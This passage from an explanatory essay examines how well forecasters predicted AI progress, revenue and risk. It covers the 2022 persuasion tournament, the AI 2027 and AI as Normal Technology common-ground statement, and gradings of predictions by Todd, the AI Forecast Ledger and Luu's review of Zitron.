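
Evidence can still affect these starting points. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of modern humans wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. Another weakness of the comparison with other species is that people design AI, whereas no other species designed humans. How much this helps depends on how well people can control the goals AI learns. The skeptics' starting point also has exceptions, such as the Industrial Revolution, and they acknowledged that no past case is a perfect match.

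The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. The skeptics doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future, and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but one of its members, with the alias Wesley, denied that the case for concern was complicated. He argued that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

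Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only about AI might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while skeptics can point to the historical record. A third agreed but did not think this excused the concerned group, because long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that the argument was not good enough.

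That conclusion is too strong, because those records come from short-term questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one large competition. A useful study would measure how much people trust such arguments on unrelated subjects, then check whether those who trust them more make better or worse forecasts.

### When peers change their minds

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about the views of people like its own members. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%.

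Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question said the same news about alignment researchers would make no difference to them. This made it the question most likely to drive the groups further apart. Both groups expected the researchers to stay as worried as they are now. If that happens, the concerned participants will become a little more worried and most skeptics will not change their views.

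Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers more likely reflect an inference about what other people have learned than conformity. Someone who sees her colleagues come in with wet umbrellas will conclude that it is raining, without giving in to social pressure. Similarly, if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising that would persuade you too. The researchers could not rule out social pressure, however, because they asked only how people would respond to the news, not why.

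An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could show everyone the same new evidence, then tell a randomly chosen half that their peers had changed their minds after seeing it. Some people in each half would give their new estimates privately and others in front of their group. If the news about peers had a much larger effect in public, social pressure would be the better explanation.

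Trusting only one's own side can prolong a disagreement even if nobody conforms. A discovery that convinces alignment researchers will quickly reach people who respect them, but skeptics will want to examine it themselves. And if each group judges experts partly by whether they agree with the group, the experts who could challenge its views will seem the least reliable. One skeptic did defer to the participants as a whole, citing the wisdom of crowds and doubling an estimate because most people's were higher, but the final estimate was only 0.02%.

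Adversarial collaboration is easier when the participants can run an experiment. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, in which rivals design a study to test their competing predictions. The scholars reported mostly minor personal conflicts and more work at the start than in an ordinary collaboration. The participants in the AI project could agree on some things to watch for, but then had to wait to see whether they happened.

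### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Some of the best-known opponents in the AI debate have had a similar experience. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, a group with members from both the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and was surprised to find none. In November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor from the other side and Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together and wrote the first draft.

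Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. A person who expects strong AGI in five years and one who expects it in 50 could accept both statements, because neither requires a view on when, or whether, it will arrive.

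Both sides also thought AI could reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that in 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. They expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides considered alignment unsolved and opposed giving current AI control of critical systems. They supported independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and warned that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

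The two sides still disagreed about what limits progress. *AI 2027* predicts that it will accelerate dramatically once AI can do all the work of AI research, probably within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would require repeated feedback from the real world, which would slow progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also have more faith in methods of controlling AI that don't depend on alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that such methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

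Both sides expect, according to Asterisk's list, that in early 2029 AI will probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 already make that look too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science and the little human help involved doesn't matter.

Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts earlier, and now thinks automated researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged, in a passage that the joint statement quotes, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (building better versions of itself). They doubt that even this would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory.

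The arrival of automated researchers alone would therefore not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that they exist and still expect experiments, data and slow customers to limit how fast AI improves and spreads. The better test is how much faster AI improves after companies start using automated researchers, and whether those improvements spread through the economy any faster than before. Both sides said in 2025 that they were working together on ways to measure which future was approaching. It would help if they also agreed, before automated researchers arrive, on how large an acceleration would count against each view.

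## How dated predictions about AI turned out

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues will have to wait for events that could show whose view is more accurate. Years ago, other forecasters made numerical predictions about AI for specific dates, many of which have passed. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but several famous people, including heads of AI companies, expected faster progress than occurred.

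### The first answers from the 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved. These included results on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages.

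| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. The four mistakes were related, because language models improved at nearly every kind of exam at once. Anyone who underestimated the models on one test was likely to underestimate them on the others.

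The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts. They could afford to do worse on AI because many of the other questions asked about rare events that never happened, where a low forecast scores well. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, shows how this works:

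penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and received a penalty of 0.95, while the experts gave 8.6% and received 0.84. If AI had failed to win gold, both penalties would have been close to zero, but the superforecasters' would have been smaller by about 0.007. At the same probabilities, the superforecasters would therefore catch up after about 17 similar questions on which the event didn't happen.

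The same feature of the questions explains why the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending current trends. The typical participant still did much better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the formula that extended trends.

Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that actual scores were at the extreme high end of what they had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

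### Todd's scoring of the next 18 months

Forecasters who saw all this happen still underestimated what came next. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters in August 2025. In October 2026, he scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but he expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to be 32% at the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

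Todd did better at forecasting METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. He expected AI to reach six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected three, and it passed three hours in April. That seems inconsistent with the 70 minutes Huxiu gives for GPT-6 Astra at the same success rate, so the two figures may come from different tests. Three of Todd's five scored forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the other two were much too low.

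He gives two reasons for them. In early 2025, progress had recently sped up, and he guessed that it would slow partway back to its earlier rate, but it didn't. He also projected test scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling, it will be 16% a year later. If it instead gains two points every six months, it will be only 8%. Scores flatten out as they near 100%, but FrontierMath scores started near the bottom of the scale.

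The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to do well on hard problems with known answers, but thought original insight would take much longer.

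Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast doesn't show that Schmidt's other views on AI are right, including his undated hope that AGI will solve climate change.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts came closer, and leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. He thought it would have been fairly accurate to assume that events the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This summarizes many statements, and some of the most famous ones were less accurate.

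### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the forecasts that proved too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the forecast's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that, overall, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they revised the estimate to about 75%.

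Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning its current rate of income projected over a full year, reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion. The gap was much wider by September 2026, when, according to Todd, the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

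Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and any single percentage depends on the method they chose. They combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% even in February, but they considered that a worse measure. On the length of coding tasks that AI can do, the pace was 104% compared with a trajectory their model produced, and 66% compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported both figures, which makes their other results easier to trust.

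*AI 2027*, which many people had treated as wild, was closer to events than most of LEAP's forecasts, even though progress was only 75% as fast as it predicted. Its hardest predictions are still to come, and being roughly right about 2025 is little evidence about whether AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence within a year.

The famous one-line predictions have done worse. The website AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest predictions about AI. In August, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five as settled and graded four of them, by Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Altman, as misses. Some of these verdicts are less clear given what the four originally said.

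In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Ledger marks this prediction wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Those numbers show that his advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about his forecast, because a hospital might need more radiologists even if software read scans better than they do. Hinton later said that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

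Musk's prediction is easier to judge. He wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The best models of late 2026 failed every one of Epoch AI's office tasks, so he was wrong on any ordinary reading, though less badly than if he had left out "probably".

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By that September, AI was not writing that much of the code across the industry. In October he said that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. He had not originally said whose code he meant, so he could count his own company's.

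Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger calls this a miss, but a claim that something may happen is hard to prove wrong. By September 2025, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, Anthropic's coding agent was already earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, so people were using at least one agent for work. Karpathy, who tried agents that fall and found that they "just don't work", would probably have agreed with the Ledger.

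### Zitron's predictions of collapse

Skeptics have made predictions too. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, is one of the most quoted critics of the AI industry. In 2026, Dan Luu, a programmer who once worked at Google, reviewed Zitron's forecasts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Luu says he has no strong position on AI progress and no special financial interest in it, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI laboratory.

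Luu's main example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google, Microsoft and their peers no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and another 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by at least 15% in 2025. Zitron argued that these companies were pushing AI into everything because they had run out of other ways to grow. Their accounts don't support that, though Meta could still be in a slow decline.

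Zitron also made more specific predictions. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints the part of Luu's review that covers them. Zitron thought that Cursor, the company behind the code editor in METR's first trial, would have to sell itself cheaply, and that even $10 billion was not a plausible price. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, he answered "No later than Q2 2026".

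That quarter ended in June. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron defined the burst as a series of events in which big technology companies pull away from AI, investment stops, and AI companies decline because they can't raise money or go public. Anthropic went public in November and raised more than $81 billion. If the industry collapses in 2027, Zitron will have been right about the bubble but wrong about its timing, and an investor who had acted on his date would have lost money.

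Luu found that most of the predictions Zitron made after those forecasts were either impossible to test or not yet due. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* adds that Zitron has repeatedly announced the end of the bubble while his reasons have changed. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses got too little value from AI to keep paying for it.

Zitron does not appear to have replied to Luu. Tsai quotes a reader who defends Zitron's broader claims, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI may never earn enough to cover their commitments, that managers push AI on staff without understanding it, and that too many data centers could drag down the wider financial system. All three claims could be true, but none has a date, so Luu's review is not evidence against them.

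The computer scientist Ben Recht objects to this kind of scoring altogether. In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), he distinguishes forecasts from diagnoses and says that critics mostly offer diagnoses. He rereads essays about AI from before the first capable language models and finds that they still accurately describe the people who build AI and what those people believe. That is a fair defense of criticism about motives and power, but it doesn't cover Zitron's claims about Meta, because a diagnosis that a company is dying implies a prediction about its financial results.

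Zitron's record also doesn't represent that of all skeptics. The blogger Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, complains that the media keep presenting Zitron as the AI skeptic when better qualified and more accurate critics are available. Marcus says in *A brief update* that his December 2022 predictions of a flood of AI-generated misinformation and of deaths connected with chatbots have come true. He is grading his own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo were. Still, someone can predict a technology's harms well but its rate of improvement poorly, and Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast suggests that he may be an example.

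### Why forecasts for 2025 did better

One set of forecasts seems to contradict this pattern of underestimates. Epoch AI analyzed a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025. The table gives the best scores when the survey opened. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score soon afterward, the newer score is in parentheses.

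| Test | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research on machine learning | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of a human expert.)

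Epoch AI called the forecasts mostly accurate, except the one for Cybench. That judgment is a little generous, because Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, and a later correction raised the result to 72.6%. Even so, these forecasters did far better than the tournament's participants.

The respondents had an easier job partly because they were looking ahead about one year instead of three. ChatGPT did not exist in the summer of 2022, when the three-year forecasts were made. The test scores were also easier to forecast, because most of the tests already had a recent score and a visible trend, and o3 had just raised two of the scores sharply. Companies were training their models to do well on tests of this kind, and some respondents cited this when they explained their forecasts.

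The forecasts also depended on who answered. The AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their forecasts can be compared with LEAP's on one test, FrontierMath. The AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, who was more hopeful than most of his panel, forecast 32% months later, for a date a year further on. The different dates can't explain the gap, because a later date should have made his forecast higher.

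Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted AI progress about as well as those who expected them sooner. Following the tests closely may have helped more than believing in a short timeline.

The same people did worse on questions less related to the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

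### Capability and revenue, jobs and growth

The misses on revenue are the most surprising, because financial forecasts are usually too optimistic. Part of the AI Digest survey's error came from an old starting figure. The survey quoted $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

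Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd guessed that the leading companies would reach $225 billion by December, and revenue is the only subject on which he thinks he may have been too optimistic.

Forecasts about the wider economy have had the opposite result. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds that it has had none. Revenue of a hundred billion dollars a year is huge for two young companies but is only about 0.3% of the American economy, so their sales could double again without making much difference to national statistics.

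Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that a prediction about what AI will be able to do can be right even when a prediction about its effect on jobs is wrong. Software for reading scans improved and hospitals bought it, but they kept hiring radiologists, so anyone who predicted job losses would have been wrong by thousands of jobs.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models grow more impressive at the rate the optimists predict and more useful at the rate the doubters predict. The figures for jobs and growth support his view. Revenue fits it less well, unless customers are paying for usefulness they hope to get later.

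Nobody deserves much credit yet for predicting that the economy would stay normal. In the tournament, a formula that predicted no change beat the typical participant, and a forecast that employment will be about the same in two years is nearly always right. Todd made that forecast even though he thinks AGI could well arrive by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to change slowly for decades. The stable job market of 2026 was likely under both views, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. A stable job market in 2032 would be much harder to reconcile with Todd's view.

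### Accuracy and the risk of catastrophe

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament did not agree about the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so a participant's accuracy did not help predict whether they were worried about AI.

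This does not prove that there is no connection. There were only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, and all had answers within about three years. The groups in the tournament also had very similar scores, which makes it hard to tell what correlates with accuracy.

The experts gave the four AI results in the first table an average probability about two and a half times as high as the superforecasters did, and they were also far more worried about extinction. But those results bear on only part of that worry. To expect a catastrophe, a person has to believe both that AI will become extremely capable and that people will fail to control it. The Olympiad medal gives evidence about the first belief but almost none about the second. Andreessen expects AI to improve enormously and calls the danger a category error, and he could have forecast the medal as well as anyone.

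Even the outcome in 2100 might not show which of two moderate estimates was better. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100 at 99.62%, and the median expert put it at 97%. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.03, so someone who had trusted the two equally should favor the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%. A long series of such forecasts could separate the two groups, but this one can be scored only once. Survival would be strong evidence only against extreme views. Anyone who had been 99.5% sure of extinction by 2100 would have given survival a 0.5% chance, about a 200th of the superforecasters' figure.

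*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a list of open research problems, asks whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) A similar question applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds. Someone who asks an AI for the probability of an AI catastrophe is relying on an ability that nobody has tested yet.

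### Who chooses the questions

The success rate in any record of predictions depends on which predictions it includes. AI Forecast Ledger counts one success in five, which makes AI forecasters look unreliable, but it favors predictions that drew attention. Predictions draw attention by being bold, and bold predictions usually fail. Todd scored whole panels on questions that someone else had written in advance and found that the forecasters were too cautious.

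The Ledger's one success shows another problem, which is that a table of hits and misses leaves out how likely the forecaster thought each event was. The Ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting, in a public disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a chance of at least 16% and Christiano 8%. The result modestly favors Yudkowsky, with a likelihood ratio of about 2, but he had thought AI might well not win the medal.

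People who write forecasting questions tend to ask about what they find important. Epoch AI says that the AI Digest's survey roughly follows the worldview of *AI 2027*, and about half of its questions concern tests related to AI research. A survey designed by Narayanan and Kapoor might have asked how many hospitals let software read a scan without a doctor, or how often an AI agent books the wrong flight. Forecasters might have overestimated AI on those questions.

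Short-term questions resolve first, so early results overrepresent them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this favors AI in ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, because the questions resolved so far lean toward short periods and subjects with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. Good Judgment has an interest in making this criticism because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the tournament's first 38 questions lean the same way.

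One way to reduce selection bias is to use a list that someone else made. Luu (2022) checked the records of futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, so he could not pick only those with poor records. His review of Zitron lacks this safeguard, because he chose Zitron for being so widely quoted.

Another approach is to wait for the answers to questions that people set long ago. The tournament still has 134 unanswered questions, and the next group comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Unlike most claims about AGI, this question specifies who will judge it, but the answer will depend on how Bostrom decides to use the term.
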